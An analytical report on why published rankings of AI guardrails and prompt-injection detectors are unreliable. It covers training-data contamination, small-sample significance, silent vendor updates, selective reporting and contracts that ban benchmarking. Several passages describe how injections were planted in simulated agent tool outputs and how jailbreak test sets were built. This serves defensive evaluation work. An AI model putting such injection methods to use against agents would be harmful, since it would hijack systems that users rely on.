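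Other detector researchers have adopted the leave-one-dataset-out test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors on unfamiliar kinds of attack, notes that the Gate evaluation used it to check whether thresholds carry over to new data. At Microsoft, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used it in *CorrectGuard* to test models that predict when a guardrail's verdict is wrong.

The test is less reliable when two data sets were built the same way, because leaving one out still leaves similar prompts in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another data set, and expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap. More fundamentally, the test requires retraining the detector many times. It can assess a way of building detectors, but an outsider can't apply it to Amazon's or Lakera's finished product.

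### Public prompts and new ones

An outsider can test a finished product on new prompts instead. Young did this with the ten downloadable guardrails described earlier. Of the 1,445 prompts, 145 were new and the rest came from public collections. The table shows accuracy for the nine guardrails with separate published results. The last column is calculated from Young's figures, as explained below.

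| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop, in points | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14.2 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 15.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 |
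| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The ranking changed along with the scores. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from first place to fifth, and LlamaGuard-3-1B rose from sixth to first.

Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, but concedes that the data can't prove it. Any test of that explanation has to account for the different mix of prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) were harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones (62%). A guardrail that passes most harmless prompts and misses most harmful ones will be less accurate on the new set even if it performs as before on each kind. If it passes a share S of harmless prompts and flags a share D of harmful ones, the expected drop in accuracy is 0.316 × (S − D), where 0.316 is the difference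 between the two sets' shares of harmful prompts.

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, S is 97.3% and D is 21.8%, so the mix alone would cause a drop of 23.8 points. The actual drop was 26.2 points, so the result is almost no evidence of contamination.

These counts involve a small reconstruction because the rows of Young's data table sum to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total. The extra prompts are all in the harmless column. The most likely explanation is that the table includes 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts that Young didn't use. The published accuracies fit the lower total. With the extra 100 prompts, LlamaGuard-3-8B would have scored about 51.6% overall instead of 48.4%. The table and a later breakdown of errors also give different numbers of jailbreaks from each of two public collections, but the same combined total.

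For Qwen3Guard-8B, the mix explains only 3 points of the 57-point drop. The published figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. Young gives a margin of error of plus or minus 8.2 points for accuracy on the new set, so chance can't explain the drop either.

But the new prompts may have been harder, or less clearly harmful. Young wrote them and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles of attack expected to succeed. The published examples include a customer asking for a late refund because a grandmother died, and the question "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" Many companies would want both answered, but Young's test counted a guardrail as wrong if it let prompts in these categories through.

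The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a labelling policy that covers violence, crime, sexual content, personal data, self-harm, unethical acts, political misinformation, copyright and jailbreaks. The refund request doesn't fit any of these categories, so the model would arguably be right to pass it.

Ambiguous prompts are also the most likely to draw Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "Controversial". Young describes how the test software interpreted the models' answers, but mentions only "safe" and "unsafe", not "Controversial". If the software counted "Controversial" as "safe", Qwen3Guard's score would have fallen more on the new prompts than the scores of guardrails with only two verdicts.

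Qwen3Guard-8B labels some prompts "Controversial", and its scores can change greatly depending on whether that label counts as harmful or safe. On Aegis, a public set of prompts, the Qwen team reported an F1 of 91.4 when it counted as harmful and 76.0 when it counted as safe. On ToxicChat, the scores were 68.9 and 82.8 respectively. To calculate the model's average over seven English sets, the team used the higher score for each set. That gave 90.0, ahead of the best rival, PolyGuard, at 87.0. If the team had counted the label the same way throughout, Qwen3Guard-8B would have averaged 86.2 or 86.3, below PolyGuard.

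Guardrail products can also score poorly on existing prompts. When Faulkner and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-8B on 13 public data sets, it averaged 68% accuracy and missed 46% of the items it should have flagged. Several of those sets test for prompt injection, which isn't a content-moderation model's main task.

Contamination remains possible because some of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, long before Qwen3Guard's release, and its developers don't name the sources of the seed prompts they used to generate training data. The large drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite model suggest that their scores on well-known jailbreaks won't carry over to subtler requests. Young's test can't show whether the scores dropped because the models had memorized the jailbreaks or because subtler requests are harder.

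Young also recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B where a company expects new attacks. Granite-Guardian caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it caught only about half of both the new and the public ones, and it wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless prompts. Flagging prompts by coin toss would have no expected drop, and its expected score of 50% on the new prompts would beat eight of the nine guardrails.

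### Checking a detector's training data

A few developers publish their training data, so it can be checked more directly. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, searched the training data of PIGuard, which came second on prompt injection in the test by Waibl and colleagues, and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu then compared PIGuard with 14 other detectors, setting each one's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard came first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of injections, but thirteenth on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, where it caught 2.1%.

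Liu built the AgentDojo test by first replaying the tool calls that solve each task, with no attacks present, and labelling the outputs harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. This method avoids arguments about labels and produces the kind of text that a detector inside an agent would have to screen.

BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu's main test used only the test half, and Liu found none of those attacks in PIGuard's training data. Adding the training half to the test raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%. PIGuard's advantage came mainly from training on the same kinds of emails, tables and code as the test, with attacks from the same source inserted in the same way. A developer could therefore truthfully deny having trained on the test attacks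 and still have a large advantage.

The 2.1% figure understates PIGuard's ability to detect attacks, because much of its trouble on AgentDojo came from flagging ordinary tool output. At its default threshold, it caught about three quarters of the injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs, including a password-change confirmation that it gave the maximum score. To reduce false alarms to 1%, Liu had to raise the threshold so far that PIGuard missed nearly all the attacks.

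Having seen an attack's wording in training didn't seem to help PIGuard much when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in product names returned by τ-bench, a simulated customer-service system. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't. The comparison is rough because only nine of the attacks were unseen.

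Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both agent tests. The training sources that Liu searched for it shared no text with any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. It caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA. PIGuard's developers could therefore advertise a 57-point lead over Horizon-Labs, which could advertise an 80-point lead over PIGuard on a different test. Both claims would be accurate, and an outsider who repeated either test exactly would get the same result.

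Rankings of all 15 detectors were just as unstable. About 53 of the 105 pairs of detectors came out in the same order on both BIPIA and AgentDojo, roughly what chance would produce. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01. Even between the two agent tests, τ was only 0.28. Rankings by false-positive rate agreed much better, at 0.67, so a buyer can learn more about false alarms than about detection from someone else's agent test.

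Liu tested only detectors that anyone can download or request, and could audit the training data of just two of them. All the tests in this section also use fixed attacks. Scores on fixed attacks overstate how well a guardrail protects against attackers who adapt to it.

### Who wrote the test

A test can favour a product because of who or what wrote it, even if nobody trained the product on that test. Waibl and colleagues found an example in their first content-moderation run, where a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and won by a wide margin. The result made them suspicious because they had used an uncensored Mistral model to write 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. After a model from outside the comparison paraphrased those 380, the small Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%.

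The other 720 prompts stayed the same, so a three-point loss means the model missed roughly 33 more of the paraphrased prompts, or about 9% of them. No other system's score changed much, so the paraphrasing hadn't simply made the prompts harder. Waibl and colleagues think the Mistral model had picked up a fingerprint, a statistical regularity in a related model's writing.

One model's three-point drop is weak evidence for that mechanism, and they had no independent test for a fingerprint. They did check whether an advantage remained after the paraphrasing. Most systems still did slightly better on the synthetic prompts than on the others, and Mistral's models did not benefit more than the rest. The original effect was large enough to decide a ranking, since only two points separate the small Mistral model, at 92.9%, from the winner in the final results.

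Lakera's PINT benchmark may also favour the company's own product, because some of the attacks come from Lakera's database, which includes messages that people typed into Gandalf, its prompt-injection game. Lakera created PINT with private data because, according to its *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, developers have fitted their detectors so closely to public prompt-injection benchmarks that high scores on them have become uninformative.

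Lakera says it has not directly trained Lakera Guard on any PINT input and never will, even if a user submits one to the product. Nothing in the published results contradicts this. But the promise covers only the test items, and the company's database may hold thousands of similar attacks by the same players. PIGuard did very well on BIPIA's unseen attacks after training on related ones. Fomin's simple classifier scored 20 points higher on Mosscap, another collection of attacks that Lakera published, when its training data included part of that collection. A commercial detector with broad training data would probably gain less, but Lakera Guard's lead over Amazon on PINT is only 5.3 points.

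Some rivals may also have an advantage, because PINT includes attacks from public collections that they could have trained on. Lakera puts its own attacks and the public ones in separate categories, but its results table gives only one overall score for each product. Lakera could publish the scores by category without releasing any prompts, and those scores would show whether Lakera Guard's lead depends on attacks from Lakera's own database.

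## Small samples, product updates and selective reporting

Even with equal settings and neutral test data, a guardrail can come first only because of which prompts were sampled. The result can also go out of date when a vendor updates its product. Readers see only the results that a vendor chose to publish.

### A lead of ten prompts

In the test by Li and colleagues, DKnownAI Guard caught 822 of 852 harmful prompts, compared with 812 for Lakera Guard. It let through 150 of 166 harmless prompts, compared with 149 for Amazon's service. Li and colleagues conclude that their product ranks first on both measures. They give no confidence intervals or significance tests, but some of these can be calculated from the counts.

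The simplest test treats the two products as if each had been given its own random sample of prompts. The detection rates are 96.5% and 95.3%, a gap of 1.17 points. Together the products caught 1,634 of 1,704 prompts, so the pooled rate p is 95.9%, and the standard error of the gap is √(p(1 − p)(1/852 + 1/852)), or 0.96 points. The gap is z = 1.22 standard errors wide. Two equally good products would produce a gap at least this large in about 22% of such tests, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance.

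Both products were tested on the same prompts, so their results can be compared with a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the prompts on which they disagreed. If the products are equally good, each of those prompts is equally likely to have been caught by either one. If b is the number that only the first product caught and c the number that only the second caught, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

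DKnownAI Guard missed 30 harmful prompts and Lakera Guard missed 40. If both products missed k of the same prompts, then b = 40 − k and c = 30 − k, so b − c is 10 and the statistic is 100 / (70 − 2k). It exceeds 3.84 only if k is at least 22.

| Missed by both | Only DKnownAI caught | Only Lakera caught | p, McNemar's formula | p, exact coin-toss count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
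| 10 | 30 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 22 | 18 | 8 | 0.0499 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The formula is an approximation that runs slightly low when there are few disagreements. The exact count requires 25 shared misses.

Li and colleagues don't report the overlap, but results from Waibl and colleagues give a rough idea of it. Their counts for three leading specialised guardrails imply that, in each pair, the better one shared 71%, 79% or 84% of its misses with the other. DKnownAI Guard would need to share 73% of its misses with Lakera Guard by the formula, or 83% by the exact count, so its lead could easily fall on either side of the threshold. Li and colleagues could settle this by publishing the overlap.

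Its lead over the other two products doesn't depend on the overlap. Even with no shared misses, the statistic would be 45 against Amazon's service and 69 against Microsoft's.

On harmless prompts, by contrast, DKnownAI Guard's lead is not statistically significant, however much the products' false alarms overlap. It raised one fewer false alarm than Amazon's service, so relabelling one prompt that only Amazon's service flagged would produce a tie. It raised five fewer than Lakera Guard. The case most favourable to DKnownAI is that Lakera Guard flagged all the harmless prompts that DKnownAI Guard did, plus five more, and even then the p-value is 0.06. The 95% interval for DKnownAI Guard's own false-positive rate runs from about 6% to 15%, which is too wide to rank it against either product.

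### Leaders that can't be separated

Waibl and colleagues handle the same problem much better in their benchmark, BELLS-O. They ran nearly every content-moderation system five times and gave each detection rate a 95% interval based on the number of prompts. Results differed little between runs. GPT-5.2's average detection rate of 89.5% was uncertain by 0.6 points from run to run, while its interval based on the number of prompts was 87.6% to 91.2%. Only more prompts, not more runs, could have narrowed that interval.

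They then applied McNemar's test to all ten pairs among the five systems with the highest detection rates. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, so Waibl and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests and here lowers it to 0.5%. The table gives the results for the leader, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on 1,100 harmful prompts.

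| Compared with | Lead, in points | Only Qwen3Guard caught | Only the other caught | p | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.5 | 40 | 23 | 0.044 | No |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 1.8 | 29 | 9 | 0.002 | Yes |
| ministral-3b | 1.9 | 46 | 25 | 0.018 | No |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 2.0 | 34 | 12 | 0.002 | Yes |

Qwen3Guard's lead over ministral-3b is larger than its lead over Granite Guardian, but only the smaller lead is significant. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian miss mostly the same prompts, so a paired test can detect a smaller difference between them. That difference is significant even though their separate 95% intervals overlap (93.4% to 96.1% for Qwen3Guard and 91.4% to 94.4% for Granite Guardian), so readers can't judge a paired comparison by whether the error bars overlap.

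In a five-way comparison on prompts, Waibl and colleagues report a top group of Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-120b and ministral-3b. In the same comparison on model responses, none of the ten pairs differs significantly.

Which systems fall in the top group depends partly on how many tests Waibl and colleagues ran. Comparing every pair of the 24 systems would take 276 tests and require a significance cutoff of about 0.02%, which neither of Qwen3Guard's significant leads would meet. They also warn that a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two systems are equivalent. The 1,100 prompts were too few to tell whether ministral-3b is as good as Qwen3Guard.

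A large test set can contain less information than its size suggests. One of the BELLS-O jailbreak sets has about 8,200 harmful prompts, but all of them are disguised versions of ten requests. If a guardrail recognizes one of those requests as harmful, it will probably catch hundreds of its versions. Waibl and colleagues estimate a design effect of about 53 for this set, which means the detection rate is as uncertain as if it had been measured on about 155 unrelated prompts. When they adjusted for clustering in the jailbreak tests, two of the ten comparisons among the leading guardrails were no longer statistically significant. A vendor that turns a few hundred attacks into 20,000 by translating and rewording them will get error bars that are too narrow unless it makes the same adjustment.

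Significance tests also account only for chance variation from sampling similar prompts. Young compared all 45 pairs of ten guardrails using McNemar's test with a correction for multiple comparisons, and Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over every other guardrail was significant. However, it ranked fifth on the prompts Young had newly written.

### Replies that vary or never arrive

Generalist models also add some randomness because they sample their words, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove it. In five identical runs at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no readable verdict on between 260 and 299 of the 1,400 content-moderation prompts.

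Many testers don't measure this variation. Young ran each prompt once per model, with sampling at a low temperature of 0.1. Waibl and colleagues ran their jailbreak test once, at each provider's default temperature, and acknowledge that they assumed the variation was small. They think it could be larger in the jailbreak test than in content moderation, because disguised prompts are more often borderline.

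Missing verdicts can matter more than random ones. On content moderation, gpt-oss-20b detected about 62% of the harmful prompts it answered. The width of the published interval implies that it answered roughly 830 of the 1,100. Counting the missing replies as misses lowers the rate to about 47%, and counting them as catches raises it to about 71%. Which rate applies to a buyer depends on whether the application blocks a prompt or lets it through when the filter fails to answer.

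In the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, 1,891 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies broke off before giving a verdict, and 1,005 of those were replies to harmless prompts. The published false-positive rate leaves these out, so it covers only the harmless prompts that the model classified. Waibl and colleagues mark such rates with an asterisk and list the number and cause of the missing verdicts, so a reader can recalculate the rates using a different rule for missing verdicts.

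### Products that change between tests

Companies other than Amazon also change the models behind their hosted guardrails, so an outsider who repeats a published test months later may be testing a different product.

Waibl and colleagues compared most of their content-moderation results with a run from about six months earlier. On prompts, 17 of 22 systems stayed within two percentage points of their earlier detection rate, including seven guardrails that the team downloaded and ran on its own machines. Most of the larger changes came from the team's own scoring code and settings. But Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, and its detection rate on responses rose by 7.8 percentage points. Waibl and colleagues think a vendor update is the most likely cause, although the earlier response test included 100 hate-speech items that they later dropped.

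GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 points between the two tests, for reasons that could not be identified. It came thirteenth in the newer results, where its earlier rate of 93.8% would have put it second. Both tests used the same model name, but a provider can change the software and hardware it uses to run a model without changing the name.

Vendors' own records show how often these products change. Lakera's *Changelog* (2025) reports that the company improved its prompt-attack model in October 2025 "based on observed misclassifications". It then updated its moderation models to reduce false positives, especially about weapons (Lakera, 2026), and has since retrained its prompt-injection model to cover new attack variants. These notes don't report how much any score changed.

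OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them. An update can therefore change a guardrail's operating point even if the tester copies the old threshold exactly, though it won't necessarily. In BELLS-O, the detection rate of OpenAI's moderation service moved by only 0.1 points on prompts and 1.0 on responses.

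Since May 2026, users of Google's guardrail service have been able to choose which version of the filters to run, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. This helps with reproduction, but a version number may still cover several models. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a new model for detecting prompt attacks in version 3 in May and an upgraded content filter in the same version in July. A tester would need to record the date as well as the version.

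Generalist models have the same problem when a tester rents access to them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services running models whose weights anyone can download, which a tester might reasonably have expected to stay the same. Two providers declined to share details of suspected changes, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites 2022 work by Chen and colleagues, who found significant shifts in a third of the machine learning services they tested.

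The clearest evidence that silent updates can reorder a ranking comes from a toxicity filter. Researchers have long used the Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is, to compare language models. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with it in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In a public collection of about 99,000 prompts, the number it rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 in under three years.

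They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public leaderboard that was then about six months old. The main toxicity score changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs. Models added recently kept their scores, as one would expect if the filter had changed after the older models were tested.

Guardrail leaderboards can become outdated in the same way. PINT's results, for example, date from April 2024 to February 2025. Lakera invites other vendors to contribute results for their products, so the scores are likely to come from different months. If a rival improves its filter after a test, its old score stays on the leaderboard until somebody tests the filter again.

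Updates also make failed reproductions hard to interpret. If an outsider repeats a vendor's test and no longer finds the vendor ahead, the vendor can reply that its rival has improved since the original test. That may be true, but nobody can check without access to the old versions. Downloadable guardrails avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the exact files.

### Choosing what to publish

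A vendor can run an honest test and still mislead by publishing only some of the results. Suppose a vendor tests its own product and three equally good competitors on eight unrelated data sets. Its product has a one in four chance of coming first on each, so it has a 1 − (3/4)⁸, or 90%, chance of coming first on at least one. The vendor can then publish the result from that data set and leave out the other seven.

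Nothing suggests that Li and colleagues did this, since they pooled samples from eight collections, but readers can't tell whether they considered others. They had previously evaluated DKnownAI Guard on the S-Eval benchmark and a private data set, and they explain that they changed the data to cover attacks on AI agents. This reason is sensible, but by their own description three of the eight new collections cover only jailbreaks and harmful content.

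The choice of measure can matter just as much. In the BELLS-O jailbreak test, Lakera Guard's detection rate was significantly higher than those of each of the next four systems, by 4.7 to 8.3 points. Lakera could truthfully advertise the best jailbreak detection in an independent benchmark of 19 systems and leave out its false-positive rate of 81.9%. A vendor can also choose which rivals to include in a comparison. On content moderation, Lakera Guard's detection rate ranked eleventh among 24 systems, but first among the three proprietary moderation services.

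A company can also test many versions of its own product and publish the best score. The best-documented example involves Chatbot Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a chatbot that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points wins about 52%.

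Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the Arena and published scores only for the ones they chose. Meta had 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the company with 27 variants then publicly released one model, which ranked second.

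How much this raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but describe the result inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. As with repeated tuning trials, the gain grows with the spread of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

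LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, also makes this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the simulation's spread was an arbitrary choice. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real Arena. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the reply is right, but it doesn't answer the criticism. With this much noise, a company that can discard the lower of two scores gains about six points on average, even though the models are identical.

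Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best version is good, which is true if the company releases the version it tested, but Singh and colleagues note that the Arena did not guarantee this.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic labs. LMArena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, disclose in the paper that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena did promise that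 if a company tests more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score will count as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

Guardrail vendors can test more freely than the companies on the Arena. They can try any number of versions on their own prompts without anyone's permission, and outsiders have no record of the attempts. Continued voting also corrects a lucky score on the Arena, but one in a vendor's published table stays uncorrected until someone reruns the test on new prompts.

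## Vendor-run tests and contract limits on outside testing

Buyers get many of their guardrail rankings from companies that sell guardrails. In each of five such rankings, the publisher's own product came first. Some vendors' contracts forbid customers to benchmark the product or publish the results, which limits outside testing.

### Five home wins

Lakera, GuardionAI, NeuralTrust and the maker of DKnownAI Guard published four of the five tests. The fifth comes from Alice, which sells a guardrail called WonderFence. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) reports that the company ran six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts included attacks, ordinary harmless questions, and harmless questions with alarming keywords, such as "How does a denial-of-service attack work?"

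Alice's product had the highest precision and F1. It had the second-highest detection rate, behind a Deepset detector that flagged 77% of the harmless prompts. Its false-positive rate was the second-lowest, at 5.4% compared with 2.8% for Microsoft's filter.

| Publisher | Products with scores | Where its own product ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | At least four | First on the PINT Score |
| GuardionAI | Four | First on F1 |
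| DKnownAI | Four | First on detection and false-positive rates, both narrowly |
| NeuralTrust | Three | First on jailbreak detection |
| Alice | Six | First on F1 and precision, second on detection and false-positive rates |

If the products in each test were equally good and every vendor published its results regardless of the outcome, all five publishers would come first at most about once in 1,150 tries (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/6). Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation. But these five tests are a convenience sample, and a vendor whose product lost had little reason to publish.

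Vendors do sometimes print their losses, as Goehausen and Sousa did for Gate and Fomin did for Zenity's classifier.

All five rankings include Amazon and Microsoft, and neither company won any of them. Their filters may be weaker than a specialist's, since guardrails are a small part of the large cloud platforms both companies sell. Their settings are also the easiest for a tester to get wrong. In Alice's test, Amazon's service had an F1 of 0.382 in French and 0.011 in Chinese. The Chinese score may be near zero because the filter was running in a mode that doesn't support Chinese, but Johnston doesn't list the settings.

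Of the five winners, only Lakera Guard has a score in another publisher's ranking, where it came second to DKnownAI Guard by detection rate. A buyer who reads all five rankings therefore still can't tell which winner is best.

IBM cited results from an outside benchmark, GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created from 40 data sets. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places, including the first three. The top four Granite models scored 85% or 86%, and the best model from another company scored 82%.

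This is better evidence than a win on a vendor's own test because IBM didn't choose the prompts or the rivals. It still has the problems of public test data, though. Only five of the 40 data sets were new, and the GuardBench paper came out before IBM released the models, so any developer could have obtained most of the prompts. IBM Research quotes a team member saying that the models did well on benchmarks the team "hadn't tested them on", which is a weaker claim than not having trained on them. On prompts Waibl and colleagues assembled later, a newer Granite Guardian model had the third-highest detection rate of 24 systems, so IBM's strong result seems to have carried over fairly well.

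### Bias or a good fit

A vendor can win its own benchmark without rigging it. Lakera built Lakera Guard to catch attempts to override an application's instructions, and its benchmark measures the same thing, so Lakera Guard is likely to do well. A company more worried about requests for dangerous information would build a different product and test, and could honestly win on that test.

An outsider can at least partly tell the two explanations apart by testing the same job with different prompts. The vendor's product should keep most of its lead if it simply suits the job, but the lead should shrink if it came from a badly configured rival or a threshold chosen after seeing the results. Waibl and colleagues ran something close to this check on Lakera Guard. It had the highest detection rate on prompt injection, which supports the explanation that it suits the job, though it also raised many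 false alarms. Nobody seems to have run a comparable check on the other four winners.

The security company Mindgard takes a harsher view. In Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, the company describes three ways in which a buyer typically evaluates a guardrail, each of which leads back to the vendor:

- The vendor supplies a benchmark made from public attacks, many of them obvious.
- The vendor cites an independent benchmark. It may not have trained on the prompts, but it knows which benchmarks buyers look at and has almost certainly made sure its product does well on them.
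- The buyer tests the product directly, lacks the expertise to write realistic attacks, and asks the vendor how to do it.

Mindgard calls the result "marking your own homework" and compares it with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. It describes the buyer's position persuasively, but the Volkswagen comparison goes too far. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. Mindgard presents no evidence that any guardrail does something similar, and tuning a product to well-known tests is much less serious.

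Mindgard also reports that several customers found a large gap between a vendor's claimed detection rate and the results against skilled attackers, and that it has not yet found a guardrail it couldn't bypass. It gives no figures, product names or methods for either claim. Mindgard sells the independent testing it advises buyers to get, so its claims need checking as much as the vendors' do.

### Contracts that forbid benchmarks

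Under Mindgard's *End User License Agreement* (2026), customers may not "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking of the Mindgard Materials". Those materials include the software and the results it produces about the customers' own AI models. Customers may use the results only for internal business purposes and may not publish them.

A customer who breaks these restrictions faces unlimited liability, while Mindgard's own liability is in most cases capped at one year's fees. The agreement also treats any breach of the restrictions as impossible to remedy, which lets Mindgard terminate the contract immediately.

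Keeping some of this confidential is reasonable, since attackers could use a list of weaknesses in a company's chatbot. But the ban also covers comparing Mindgard's testing with a competitor's, which would not reveal any customer's weaknesses. This makes Mindgard's own performance hard to check, even though the company tells buyers to be sceptical of vendors' figures.

Miller and Heymann, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, trace bans of this kind to 1983 in *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*. That year, Oracle changed its licence after a conference paper compared the performance of seven database systems, including Oracle's. People still call such a ban a DeWitt clause, after one of that paper's authors. Miller and Heymann wrote their statement in response to a May 2021 White House executive order on cybersecurity, which called for the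 use of tools that search software for security flaws. They objected that the tools' licences stopped anyone from publishing how well the tools worked.

Three vendor licences restrict what customers can test or disclose. One forbids customers to "perform, publish, or release" benchmarks or other comparisons to third parties. Another requires the vendor's written approval before a customer discloses any output. The third forbids disclosing any comparison with other products.

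Miller published a comparison of two highly regarded tools, Fortify and Coverity, in 2009, when their licences still allowed it. He and a colleague ran the tools on code that a skilled analyst had already examined by hand. The tools found only a small share of the serious vulnerabilities that the analyst had found, and reported thousands of weaknesses that did not matter for security. The two tools also differed clearly from each other. According to Miller and Heymann, the licences for both tools would now prohibit publishing such a study.

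Like guardrails, these tools miss some threats, raise some false alarms and come with no guarantee about either, so buyers can learn how good they are only from measurements.

Some companies that sell guardrails have similar terms. Palo Alto Networks, whose products include the AI security platform Prisma AIRS, has used a licence that forbids customers from publishing any "benchmark, performance or comparison tests" of its products. The copy quoted here is undated, so the current terms may differ. NVIDIA (2026) requires customers of its enterprise software to get written permission before disclosing benchmark results or competitive analysis to a third party, with exceptions listed in a separate document.

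NVIDIA's rule has a limited effect on guardrail testing. According to NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for one of its safety models, the enterprise licence applies to the container, a ready-to-run software package, while a separate open licence applies to the publicly downloadable weights. A tester can therefore measure how well the downloaded model detects harmful text without accepting the container's terms. The restriction would still affect anyone who wanted to publish measurements of the container's speed.

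A contract with no benchmarking clause may still restrict the publication of test results. Guardrails AI publishes its own index comparing guardrails. Its *Terms of Use* (2025) have no benchmarking clause, but they let customers use the service's outputs only for internal business purposes. A guardrail's verdict on a test prompt is an output, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing a table of verdicts.

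Public documents don't establish whether Lakera bans benchmarks of Lakera Guard. Lakera's *Terms of service* (2023) contain no such ban, but they cover the company's website, not Lakera Guard. In practice, Waibl and colleagues have published scores for the product, as have the makers of DKnownAI Guard.

A guardrail tester needs to send thousands of threatening messages and working attacks, which can also break contract rules that aren't about benchmarks. Cloudflare's *Enterprise Subscription Agreement* (2025) prohibits sending obscene, threatening or unlawful material through its services. It also prohibits probing them for vulnerabilities without written consent. Mindgard's licence prohibits using its software to process harmful data.

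### Publication on conditions

AWS's general service terms, last updated in May (AWS, 2026), instead allow customers to benchmark its services and publish the results on two conditions. The customer must disclose everything needed to repeat the test, both to AWS and in the publication. The customer must also let AWS benchmark the customer's products and publish those results, even if the customer's own terms restrict benchmarking.

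The first condition would solve many of the problems with vendor-run rankings. A vendor that published a low score for Amazon's filter would have to state which policies it had switched on, what threshold it used and whether it tagged the user's text. AWS or anyone else could then repeat the test and find any mistakes.

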